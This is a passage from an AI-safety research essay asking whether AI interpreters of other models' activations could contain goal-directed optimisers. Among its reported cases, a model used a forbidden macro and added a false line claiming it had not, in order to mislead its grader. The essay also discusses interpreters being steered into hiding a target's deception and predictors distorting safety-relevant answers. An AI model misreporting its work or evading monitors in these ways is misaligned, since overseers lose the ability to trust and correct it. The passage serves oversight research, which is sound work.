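Experiments can partly answer whether training on plain prediction can produce an optimiser. The best-studied case is *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on prompts that usually contained ten example inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input. In each prompt, a different hidden linear rule connected inputs to outputs. They proved that a single simplified layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the error over the examples. When they trained such layers, the trained layers either had the same weights as in the proof or made very similar predictions. In effect, the transformer was fitting a small model to its prompt.

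This experiment trained the networks specifically to learn from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained them only to predict the next item in a sequence. Each item was a list of numbers, and in the simplest version a hidden matrix turned each item into the next one, with a little noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the network could not succeed by memorising one. It had to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far, and the objective for this estimate was

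*L*(Φ) = sum of ½‖*s*ₖ₊₁ − Φ*s*ₖ‖² over the steps so far

Here *s*ₖ is the *k*th item and Φ is the current estimate of the matrix. *L* measures how badly Φ would have predicted the items so far.

For example, take the sequence 1, 2, 4 and start with Φ = 0. The slope of *L* at that point is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves Φ to 1, which predicts 4 as the next number. A second step moves Φ to 1.5 and the prediction to 6, and a third moves them to 1.75 and 7. With further steps, Φ approaches 2, which is the correct doubling rule, and the prediction approaches the correct value of 8.

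The single-layer networks in the 2023 experiments carried out one step of this kind almost exactly. For deeper networks with simplified layers, a formula that replaced every 3,200 trained weights with 16 numbers reproduced nearly all of the behaviour. The evidence for ordinary transformers was less direct. The error of a seven-layer transformer fell along almost the same curve as the error of an improved version of gradient descent over seven steps, and probes could predict the next item more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones. Von Oswald and colleagues call the result a concrete toy model of mesa-optimisation and say it needs more study outside controlled settings.

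Later work has confirmed parts of this and disputed others. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that the trained transformer performs one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does something else. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) found that predictions improve from layer to layer faster than plain gradient descent would allow, which suggests that the transformer also uses information about how the gradient changes.

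Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, doubt that standard transformers learn a proper algorithm. Accuracy at first improved quickly as they added layers, but it hardly changed between 32 and 64 layers, where the error was still about a million times larger than the error gradient descent can reach. When they made the inputs ten times larger than in training, a 12-layer transformer's error grew by a factor of 10⁸, while gradient descent was unaffected. They traced part of the problem to standard attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, because it can't multiply numbers exactly.

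A network can also get the right answer without any search, because the best-fitting rule in problems like these can be calculated directly from a formula. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer that does this and says that experimental evidence for gradient descent emerging through training "is still unclear". *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) does the same for a transformer in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models. Whether a network uses the formula matters more for agency than which kind of descent it might use instead. Gradient descent improves a candidate step by step, but calculating the formula involves no comparison of candidates, so a network that uses the formula is not an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

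The results also don't transfer easily to large language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) studied LLaMA-7B, a model trained on natural text. Giving the model examples in its prompt changed its outputs in different ways than training it on them by gradient descent. The two methods also differed in how much the order of the examples mattered.

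These studies make it plausible that training on prediction alone can produce something close to an optimiser, at least in small networks where each input has a new hidden structure. An interpreter that reads many different target networks would face similar conditions, since each target would have its own code to work out. The evidence is much weaker for an interpreter that always reads the same target, and none of these experiments tested an interpreter of either kind.

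### What the search would be for

In the sequence experiments, the learned objective *L* measures only how well Φ accounts for the items in the current sequence. It contains no term for what happens after the prediction, and the estimate starts afresh with each new sequence. Small game-playing networks that learn to plan are different because their training rewards the results of their moves.

A search inside an interpreter would most naturally have an objective like *L*. For instance, an interpreter that reads many targets would search for the code that best accounts for the activations it is given. As with a decompiler that searches for the best-fitting program, a stronger search would improve the decoding without giving the network a preference about how people use the result.

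However, a commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* doubts that trained systems will divide neatly into an objective and the abilities that serve it, since humans don't seem to. An interpreter's search could be guided by a loose mixture of signs that a description is good, rather than by the exact objective of "a good decoding". These signs might include how well the description matches the activation, how typical its wording is and how often similar descriptions have scored well. Some of them would be unreliable guides to accuracy on unfamiliar targets, and the interpreter could then search competently for a wrong description.

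## Is a small interpreter too small to have goals?

A network's size limits which algorithms it can carry out. An agent that acts in the world needs a model of that world, a way to plan and an objective for judging plans, all of which take up capacity. A small enough interpreter can't hold all three. A weaker version of this argument is that an agent might fit, but training wouldn't use scarce capacity on one. If an interpreter needs nearly all its weights to explain its target, it has few left for anything that doesn't improve the explanations.

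A network with *n* weights of 16 bits each has at most 2¹⁶ⁿ possible settings, so training can't put into it an algorithm that takes more than 16*n* bits to specify. For the probe with 4,097 numbers, the limit is about 8 kilobytes. Programmers have fitted working chess programs into less. But making the probe wider wouldn't let it search, because capacity also depends on how many steps a network can take in sequence and how much memory it has for intermediate results.

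These limits are real, but they don't establish how small a network must be to rule out goals. Some evidence comes from small networks that have learned to plan.

### A planner with 1.29 million weights

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million weights on levels with four boxes. The network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its activations from one move to the next. During training, it earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. The researchers gave it no model of the game's rules and no planning procedure.

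In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design. They count a network as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict whether the agent would push a box off each square and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the board itself. Across the whole board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route that didn't work, then replaced it with a longer one that did.

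A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. Then they changed the network's activations to represent the short route as never taken and the first square of the long route as part of the plan. With this change in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% of attempts for walking and 4.1% for pushing.

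On harder levels, a probe from Taufeeque and colleagues predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Their interventions redirected a box in 49% of cases on average, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. The agent sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plan improves faster during these loops, and making it wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early loops. The loops seem to give the network extra passes to extend its plan, much as writing a longer answer does for a language model.

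The 2024 study found little sign that the network compared several plans by their value, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in that sense. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out much of that network's algorithm from its weights. Some activations store the planned direction of movement at each square. One set of weights extends routes forwards from boxes, and another extends them backwards from targets. An obstacle produces a negative value that spreads back along the route and erases it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Wiping the stored values from the 59 groups of activations that carry routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 groups.

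The 2025 study concludes that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. It also found a harmless mismatch between what the network learned and what training rewarded. The reward penalises every step, but the values stored along a route don't reflect its length. The network still tends to take short routes, because they connect a box to a target sooner. One could object that the network doesn't meet the strict definition, because its objective is spread over the values that routes pick up from targets and obstacles and isn't represented explicitly. Even so, a network with 1.29 million weights had a partial model of how the game works, a planning procedure and something very close to an objective, so an interpreter's small size isn't enough to show that it lacks goals.

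### Look-ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a separate, hand-written tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. It has 109 million weights and picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one doesn't, and looked for signs of the move the player would make after the opponent's reply.

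The researchers replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered board. The effect was unusually large on the square where the next move would land. In one layer, it was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. About 1.5 million numbers control how information moves between squares, and the researchers found one that often carried information from that square back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could identify the next move with 92% accuracy.

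This showed only that the network looks ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it also weighs alternatives. Disrupting the squares involved in one line of play often made the network switch to another. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak.

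In one respect, the chess network is more like an interpreter than the Sokoban network is. It was trained to predict how often the separate tree search would try each move, and was never rewarded for choosing moves that won games. Learning to predict was enough to produce look-ahead, though the network was predicting the results of a search.

The look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appeared in the middle layers but the network finally chose another, often a quieter one. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. Steering the network away from this preference recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. So if researchers found a search inside an interpreter, they would still have to check whether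 it affected the explanations. An interpreter could also have an ability that its explanations rarely reveal.

### What the small planners lacked

Sokoban uses a small grid with the same few rules on every square, so the network can reuse the same weights everywhere and needs little capacity to model its world. Its objective is about boxes, just as the chess network's look-ahead is about pieces. Neither network can represent a programmer, a training run or an off switch, so neither could have an objective about them.

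These results rule out the simplest argument from size, that a small network can't plan. The remaining argument is about world models. A planning procedure can be compact, but knowledge of people, computers and institutions takes much more room. An interpreter would need some of that knowledge to pursue goals outside its own output, and nobody knows how much room that would take.

The Sokoban network lacked this knowledge partly because it was never trained on data about people. The same would be true of a decompiler trained from scratch on weights and code, even if it had a trillion parameters. But even a small language model has been trained on a great deal of text about people and AI. An interpreter's size is therefore a poor guide to what goals it could have unless we also know what it was trained on.

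### How large does an interpreter have to be?

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it decompiles. At the same ratio, an interpreter for the Sokoban network would need over a billion weights, and one for an 8-billion-weight language model would need 8 trillion. There is no reason to think the ratio is fixed, but if a similar ratio were necessary, nobody could afford to decompile a frontier model this way.

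Interpreters of activations have an easier job because they read only a few thousand numbers at a time. Oracles and verbalisers are usually copies of their targets, so they are the same size. A copy is convenient because it already uses the target's internal representations, but several groups have built interpreters from a different model.

In *Meta-Models*, an early attempt, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) trained phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to answer yes-or-no questions about the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on topics such as sentiment, then tested whether it could tell when Llama was lying. After training on sentiment alone, it answered correctly about 75% of the time. Adding data on emotions and language identification lowered its accuracy to roughly chance, so the training transferred to lie detection in some runs, but not reliably.

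*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on size. Its method trains an adapter, a small network that translates the target's activations into inputs the interpreter can use. The interpreter first learns to reproduce the text behind an activation, then to answer questions about that text. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with the correct answer.

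| Interpreter | Target | Interpreter's size relative to target | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0.283 |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.75 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself | 1 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | 0.33 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yi-1.5-34B | 0.12 | 0.299 |

Larger interpreters did modestly better. An interpreter half the size of Llama scored about the same as a standard activation oracle built from Llama itself, which scored 0.273. The highest score came from an interpreter less than one-eighth the size of its target. Smaller interpreters also take less compute to train. A 4-billion-weight interpreter took about 14 GPU-hours for each pass through the training data, compared with about 34 for a 12-billion-weight model trained to interpret itself.

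The test was fairly easy, though. The texts were at most 64 tokens long, and the questions were about what they said, such as a person's profession. Questions like these don't get harder as the target becomes more capable. The fine-tuned interpreter also did fairly well on the classification questions without any activations, presumably because it had learned which answers were common. It needed the activations to recover specific facts, and those were among its weaker results.

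An interpreter's size seems to matter more when its input carries less context. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a network's activations down into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma models to explain a feature from its direction alone, without any example text. On 1,000 features with good reference explanations, an AI judge found that the interpreter's explanation matched the reference 15% of the time for the model with 1 billion weights, 35% for 4 billion and 49% for 27 billion. Each model explained its own features, so the network being interpreted grew along with the interpreter, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

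A single interpreter can also serve several targets. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected different models through a shared space, using a pair of simple linear adapters for each model. They then applied a verbaliser made for Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged, to five other models. From its descriptions, a classifier identified which of nine categories a text belonged to 85% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% for the verbaliser's own model and 11% by chance. The targets were all slightly or much smaller than the verbaliser, so this isn't evidence that a small interpreter can read a large model. The result does weaken the idea that an interpreter for many targets would have to search for each one's code, because the adapters do the translation in advance. But the method works only for compatible models, and in a preliminary test, models matched a reference model either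 very well or hardly at all.

### Between too small and too large

Probes are too simple to be agents, but they can still be informative. Bush and colleagues read the Sokoban network's plan using probes with only 160 weights. A probe can even outperform a verbaliser on a question fixed in advance. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Chalnev in which a verbaliser's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. But someone has to think of the question first. Bush and colleagues could guess which facts a planner would keep track of because they knew the rules of Sokoban. Nobody has a similar list of facts to look for in a frontier model that might be hiding something.

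An interpreter that answers open questions in English avoids this problem, but even the smallest one in the table has more than 450 times as many weights as the Sokoban planner. Judging by the number of weights, every interpreter of this kind is large enough to perform search. Each also starts with knowledge of the world that the small planners lacked. Shrinking an interpreter from 8 billion weights to 0.6 billion may limit how well it uses that knowledge, but there is no evidence that doing so removes the danger.

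One possible compromise is to split the work between two models. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains one model to turn an activation back into text without seeing any question, and has a separate model answer questions from that text alone. The first model then has a much narrower job, and people can read everything it passes on. It is still a fine-tuned language model, but a job this narrow might not require one.

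To show that an interpreter can be large enough to be accurate but too small to have goals, researchers would have to shrink it while keeping a capable target fixed, and test it on questions that matter for safety, such as what the target is planning or concealing. Accuracy would need to stay high well below the size at which the interpreter starts to pass tests of planning and situational awareness. At each size, researchers would also have to test the same interpreter without activations, to rule out good guessing. Repeating the experiment with more capable targets would help too, because a small interpreter is a lasting solution only if its size can grow much more slowly than theirs. The most convincing version would use an interpreter trained from scratch on data that contains nothing about people or AI. If it could still explain a capable model's plans, developers could rely on its lack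 of knowledge about people and AI as well as its small size.

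## Must an interpreter contain an agent in order to read one?

An interpreter that explains a capable model's plans has to represent those plans in some form, whatever its own size. The worry is that doing so would create an agent inside the interpreter. A good explanation of a planner covers what the planner is aiming for, which options it is weighing and which one it will choose. To get these right in many different cases, the interpreter needs a way to work out which plans serve which aims. It could then use the same mechanism to choose plans of its own, in which case training that rewarded only explanations would have produced a planner.

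### The case for an agent inside

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system that reasons about humans probably has to reason about optimisation, because humans often act as optimisers. Predicting what a person will do might even require running something similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives". They therefore expect fewer mesa-optimisers in tasks that gain nothing from modelling humans. But a model of the people who produced the training data can help even when the task isn't about people.

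Activation oracles and verbalisers read activations produced by text that people wrote, so modelling people should help them. It doesn't help the Tracr decompiler, and none of the networks it decompiles plan. A decompiler trained on networks that do plan still wouldn't need to model people, but it would have to deal with planning. The chess network learned to look ahead just by being trained to predict the results of a separate search, which is some evidence that such a task can produce planning machinery.

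Another argument starts from the fact that training can reward only a proxy for having an accurate model, such as a correct answer or a small reconstruction error. A network with a capable general reasoner inside might score very well on the proxy, because it could work out the details of each target as it ran instead of storing them. Such a reasoner could be simpler than a full model of the target. It could also have almost any objective, as long as it treated good explanations as a means to that objective. There may be many more networks of this kind than networks that just model the target accurately, so training might find one first.

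Training seems unlikely to produce a general reasoner, though. By the time one became useful, gradient descent would already have built much of an ordinary model of the target. The reasoner would also have only one input at a time to work from, while training draws on the whole dataset. And working everything out from scratch for each input takes running time, and interpreters have little of it.

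### Predicting an agent and being one

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish between predicting what agents will do and making predictions in order to influence what happens. Suppose two systems estimate whether a burglar will try the back door. Both work out the burglar's best option and conclude that the back door is likely. A predictor reports 80%, because that is what the evidence supports. The other system wants the burglary to succeed, so it reports 5% to keep anyone from locking the door. The two systems may contain the same model of the burglar and differ only in what determines their answers.

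Bengio and colleagues want to keep modelling an agent separate from being one, partly through the training data. Their proposed predictor would learn from the statement that a certain person wrote "I must not be shut down", rather than learn to continue that sentence. It would then treat the goal as a fact about the writer that needs explaining. A verbaliser's descriptions often have a similar form, since they attribute plans to the target. But an activation oracle is also trained on context prediction, which gives it practice in producing other people's words. Bengio and colleagues think that training a model to imitate people plausibly leads it to imitate their drives too.

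Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet only to predict the behaviour of agents. In one experiment, the agents moved around 11-by-11 grids that contained walls and four objects. Each agent had its own preferences among the objects and calculated the best route to satisfy them. ToMnet observed an agent in earlier grids, then predicted its behaviour in a new one, including its next step and which object it would take. One part of ToMnet condensed the agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers. When the researchers limited this list to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar numbers, even when ToMnet had learned to predict only the next step.

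A harder experiment used agents that could see only a 5-by-5 area around them. Each had to reach a certain square before going to its favourite object. The objects sometimes swapped places when the agent reached that square. If the swap happened out of its sight, the agent's next move was the same as if nothing had changed. ToMnet had access to the whole grid, but it learned to predict that such agents would act on false beliefs.

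This result helps to distinguish modelling a goal from having it. If ToMnet had adopted the agent's goal, it would have chosen moves towards the object's real position, which was in its input. Instead, it learned to predict the moves the agent would make because of its mistake.

But ToMnet may contain a planner. To predict the next step of a perfect route-finder in a new maze, a network has to produce that step, so an engineer could get a working agent by connecting the network's predictions to the route-finder's controls. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that an observer doesn't have to be able to carry out the behaviour it predicts, since it could predict only the agent's goal or a summary of its path. Good predictions therefore don't show whether ToMnet contains a planner.

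It is quite plausible that learning to model agents gives a network planning machinery, but that alone wouldn't give it aims of its own. If ToMnet does contain a planner, the planner takes its goal from whichever agent ToMnet is observing. ToMnet would itself be an agent only if some goal persisted from one observed agent to the next and influenced its predictions.

Bengio and colleagues accept that an optimiser could arise in a predictor's weights, give generally coherent explanations and distort only the answers that matter for safety. They argue that training is unlikely to produce such an optimiser, partly because it would have to coordinate its distortions across many queries. They also concede that a predictor might have internal knowledge that it can't express in words.

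### Reading a result

ToMnet's only input was behaviour. Interpreting activations is easier, because the target has already done much of the computation and its activations contain the intermediate results. The interpreter can read these without repeating the work that produced them. For example, the probes that read the Sokoban network's planned pushes were too small to compute the plans themselves.

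Something similar works for language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that these models keep a small set of intermediate results in a common format that many of their circuits can read. The researchers used the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how small changes to an activation affect the words the model is likely to produce, now or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts to get a single matrix. That matrix turns any activation from the layer into a ranked list of words.

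The lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in some code and had identified a protein's function from its sequence. The lens is a fixed matrix, which can't debug code or do biology, so the model must have done this work itself. However, the lens only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and most of the model's processing happens outside the common format.

### The rabbit plan

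Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a verbaliser's account of a plan was correct. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Claude's second line ended with "rabbit". At the line break, Claude had not yet written any of the second line, but the verbaliser's description of the activation there already mentioned a rabbit several times.

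The researchers then edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and used the reconstructor to turn both the original and the edited description into activations. The difference between the two activations, Δ, is the direction in which the edit should move Claude. They added it to Claude's own activation *h* at the line break:

*h*′ = *h* + α · ‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

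The number α sets the strength, so at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as *h*. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is good evidence that the activation contained something about the planned rhyme and that Claude used it. The verbaliser didn't have to compose the couplet to find the rhyme. Half the attempts failed, possibly because Claude also stores the plan at other layers or tokens, or because the reconstructor is inaccurate. When the researchers replaced the activation instead of adding to it, Opus 4.6 never changed its rhyme. Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently did when they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located its planning.

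Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the added vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made Claude give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did, even though the edit didn't specify which number to write. However, Claude's behaviour in this test was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

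*VERS* (2026) used the same kind of edit to change how often a reasoning model doubts itself. Without an edit, the model began its next paragraph with doubt 8.8% of the time at ordinary paragraph breaks and 96.5% of the time at breaks where the original next paragraph had begun with "Wait". The researchers kept the edit strength at 0.25 because at higher strengths even control edits suppressed doubt. A strong edit can therefore change behaviour without showing that the description was right. In the rhyme experiment, general disruption could explain why "rabbit" disappeared, but not why "mouse" and "house" replaced it.

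### When the answer isn't all there

How much an interpreter has to work out for itself depends on how much the target has already worked out. Sometimes the activation contains the full answer, and the interpreter only has to read it. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it used the tool, and a separate method for tracing the causes of an output supported this.

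Targets can also store answers they can't give. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify when a book was written, a student's native language and a blogger's age group. For nearly all of 32 ways of phrasing the question, Qwen answered more accurately from a few of the verbaliser's descriptions than from the text. The verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so if it had only recovered the text and reasoned about it, its descriptions shouldn't have given Qwen such an advantage.

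In other cases, the activation contains only part of the answer. Suppose the target has read "United States" and a researcher asks the interpreter for the country's currency. The activation contains the country but perhaps not the dollar, which the interpreter could add from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with six sets of factual questions in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to answer questions about activations was right 64% of the time on average, and so was the ordinary model given only the text. For Ministral-8B, the ordinary model did better, with 68% against 61%.

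Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations. On most of the question sets, answering from the recovered text worked about as well as interpreting the activations. When the interpreter had knowledge that the target lacked, its answers tended to draw on that knowledge, so they might have reflected inferences that the target never made.

In these tests, the interpreter only had to recall a fact to finish the thought. With a more capable target, the activation might contain an aim and a description of the situation but no plan. A capable interpreter could then work out a plan itself and attribute it to the target. The interpreter would be planning, though with the target's aim, and a researcher might easily think it was only reading the activation.

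The hardest questions are about things the target hasn't computed, such as what it would have done if the prompt had been different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpreters on such questions in *Would this change your answer?*. In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a random-number function, and it got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to predict whether changes like this would affect the target's behaviour, did no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone.

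The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But where changing the prompt did affect the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims. Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result. When they tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. This makes sense, because a model can usually answer one prompt without working out its answers to others.

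An interpreter would have to simulate the target from the state it was given to answer such questions from activations. Current interpreters don't seem to succeed at this, and they may invent an answer instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbaliser could describe things that aren't in the activation, and the reconstruction score does little to prevent this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested the score on 40 conversations. True descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but they scored higher than fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. A description has to distinguish its activation from others to score well, but it can do that with some details wrong.

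An interpreter that invents things is unreliable, but it doesn't have to contain an agent. Simulation comes closer to requiring one, and demand for it will probably grow. People often most want to know what a capable model would do in other circumstances, for instance if it thought nobody was watching. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that future interpreters will predict how changes to a model's activations would affect its behaviour, without anyone running the experiment.

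Karvonen and colleagues have trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on prompts from a source they hadn't trained on. Each model saw the whole transcript, not just a few activations, and was predicting itself, so it may have been able to use its own decision-making as the simulation. An interpreter trained to make these predictions about a capable agent would benefit much more from a working model of that agent than would an interpreter that only reads stored plans.

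### Could the activation steer its reader?

An agent might also get into an interpreter in a way that doesn't depend on what interpretive training rewards. Editing the rabbit plan and giving an activation to an oracle use nearly the same formula, which rescales a vector and adds it to a language model's residual stream. The oracle formula corresponds to a strength of 1, twice the strength at which "rabbit" disappeared. The oracle does receive a whole activation instead of the difference between two, and receives it near the start of the network. But if adding a vector can change what Claude plans to write, adding one to a copy of the target might change what the copy writes too.

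The verbaliser's design makes this more plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the activation up to make it much larger than an ordinary token's input. They suspect this lets it pass through the early layers almost unchanged and reach the layers that can read it. The target would use those layers to turn such an activation into its next words, but the verbaliser has to use them to identify a plan without carrying it out.

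Suppose the target is hiding a mistake from its user, and its activation contains the intention to hide the mistake. Inserting that activation might put the interpreter into a similar state, so that it leaves the mistake out of its explanation just when accuracy matters most. The interpreter would not need an objective of its own to do this, since the intention would come from the target and could disappear with the next input. Activations that contain a persona could be a particular problem, because adding a persona's direction to a model can make it misbehave.

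There are also reasons to doubt that this happens. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes activations as an extra type of input alongside text, and oracles train on many examples where the right response is to report on that input. Being steered by the activations would usually lower their scores. Reporting also seems to require little training, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Lindsey finding that models can sometimes name a concept researchers have injected into them.

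In one case, a verbaliser described a deceptive plan instead of helping to carry it out. Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (a kind of coding shortcut) in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The verbaliser described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. However, researchers can recognise such a case only because the verbaliser reported the deception. If it had been steered into hiding the plan, its description might have looked merely uninformative.

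Steering of this kind remains a conjecture for interpreters. The experiments above changed the target's activations and measured the target's behaviour, so they don't show how an inserted activation affects the interpreter. Building the interpreter from a different model wouldn't necessarily prevent this steering, because an adapter translates the target's activations into a form that the new model's layers can use.

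A direct test would give an interpreter activations from a model that is deceiving someone, then ask the interpreter an unrelated question, such as whether a piece of code is safe. Researchers could compare its answers with those it gives after receiving activations from an honest model, and after reading a written description of the same deception. If only the deceptive activations made its answers less honest, they would be changing the interpreter's behavior as well as informing it.

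## Does an objective that ignores consequences keep goals out?

An interpreter's training scores its descriptions for accuracy, not for their later effects, such as a decision to retrain or delete the target. Training therefore does not directly select for aims about such events. This argument applies even to a large interpreter with a broad task, unlike the arguments from narrowness and small size. Its weakness is that it concerns only the base objective, and a network may end up pursuing something else.

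### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

A *myopic objective* scores each output by itself and gives no credit for later effects. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explained the appeal of such objectives in a 2019 forum post, *Partial Agency*, by comparing beliefs to a map. A predictor should make its map accurate by changing the map rather than the territory. Ordinary training on fixed answers seems to achieve this, because nothing the predictor does can change the answers.

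Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger warn in *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) that myopic training isn't enough to guarantee myopic thinking. If training scores each run separately, the base objective is myopic across runs. The robot that goes to corner A during training so that it can go to corner B afterwards still gets full marks, because the score doesn't depend on why it went to corner A.

Looking ahead within a single answer is even easier to reconcile with myopic training, because a myopic objective can reward considering later effects even though it gives no credit for the effects themselves. The chess network was scored on one predicted move at a time, and it learned to consider later moves because that improved its predictions.

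Xu and Hubinger also raise the possibility that a network that values only its current score might still act as if it were planning for later. It would do this if it reasoned that copies of itself, working on other inputs, will make the same choice it does, and that they all gain by cooperating. An interpreter processes every input with the same weights, but it would need a good deal of situational awareness to reason this way.

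None of this shows that myopic training is likely to produce long-term aims. The forum post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that it might. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. A commenter objects that the post's examples all start with an advanced consequentialist locked in a box and told to predict, whereas in practice developers fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate. The reply is that the best-fitting model is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are more general than rules of thumb.

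An interpreter's short running time makes this less likely, as it makes any general reasoner less likely. The reply also assumes that a general reasoner will have aims about the world, but the small transformers that learned to fit a rule to each sequence showed none.

### Predictions that come true because someone made them

A myopic objective can still reward a network for influencing the world in one case, when an answer can affect the world before training scores it. That influence can then improve the answer's own score.

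Suppose an interpreter predicts whether its target will fail a safety test next week, and the developers read the prediction beforehand. If the predicted chance of failure is 50% or more, they test harder, and the true chance is 90%. Otherwise, it is 20%. Predictions of 90% and 20% would then both be accurate. But with the usual loss, −log of the probability given to what happens, the average loss is 0.33 for the first prediction and 0.50 for the second. A system that minimised its expected loss would therefore predict 90%, making failure more likely just because the result would be easier to predict.

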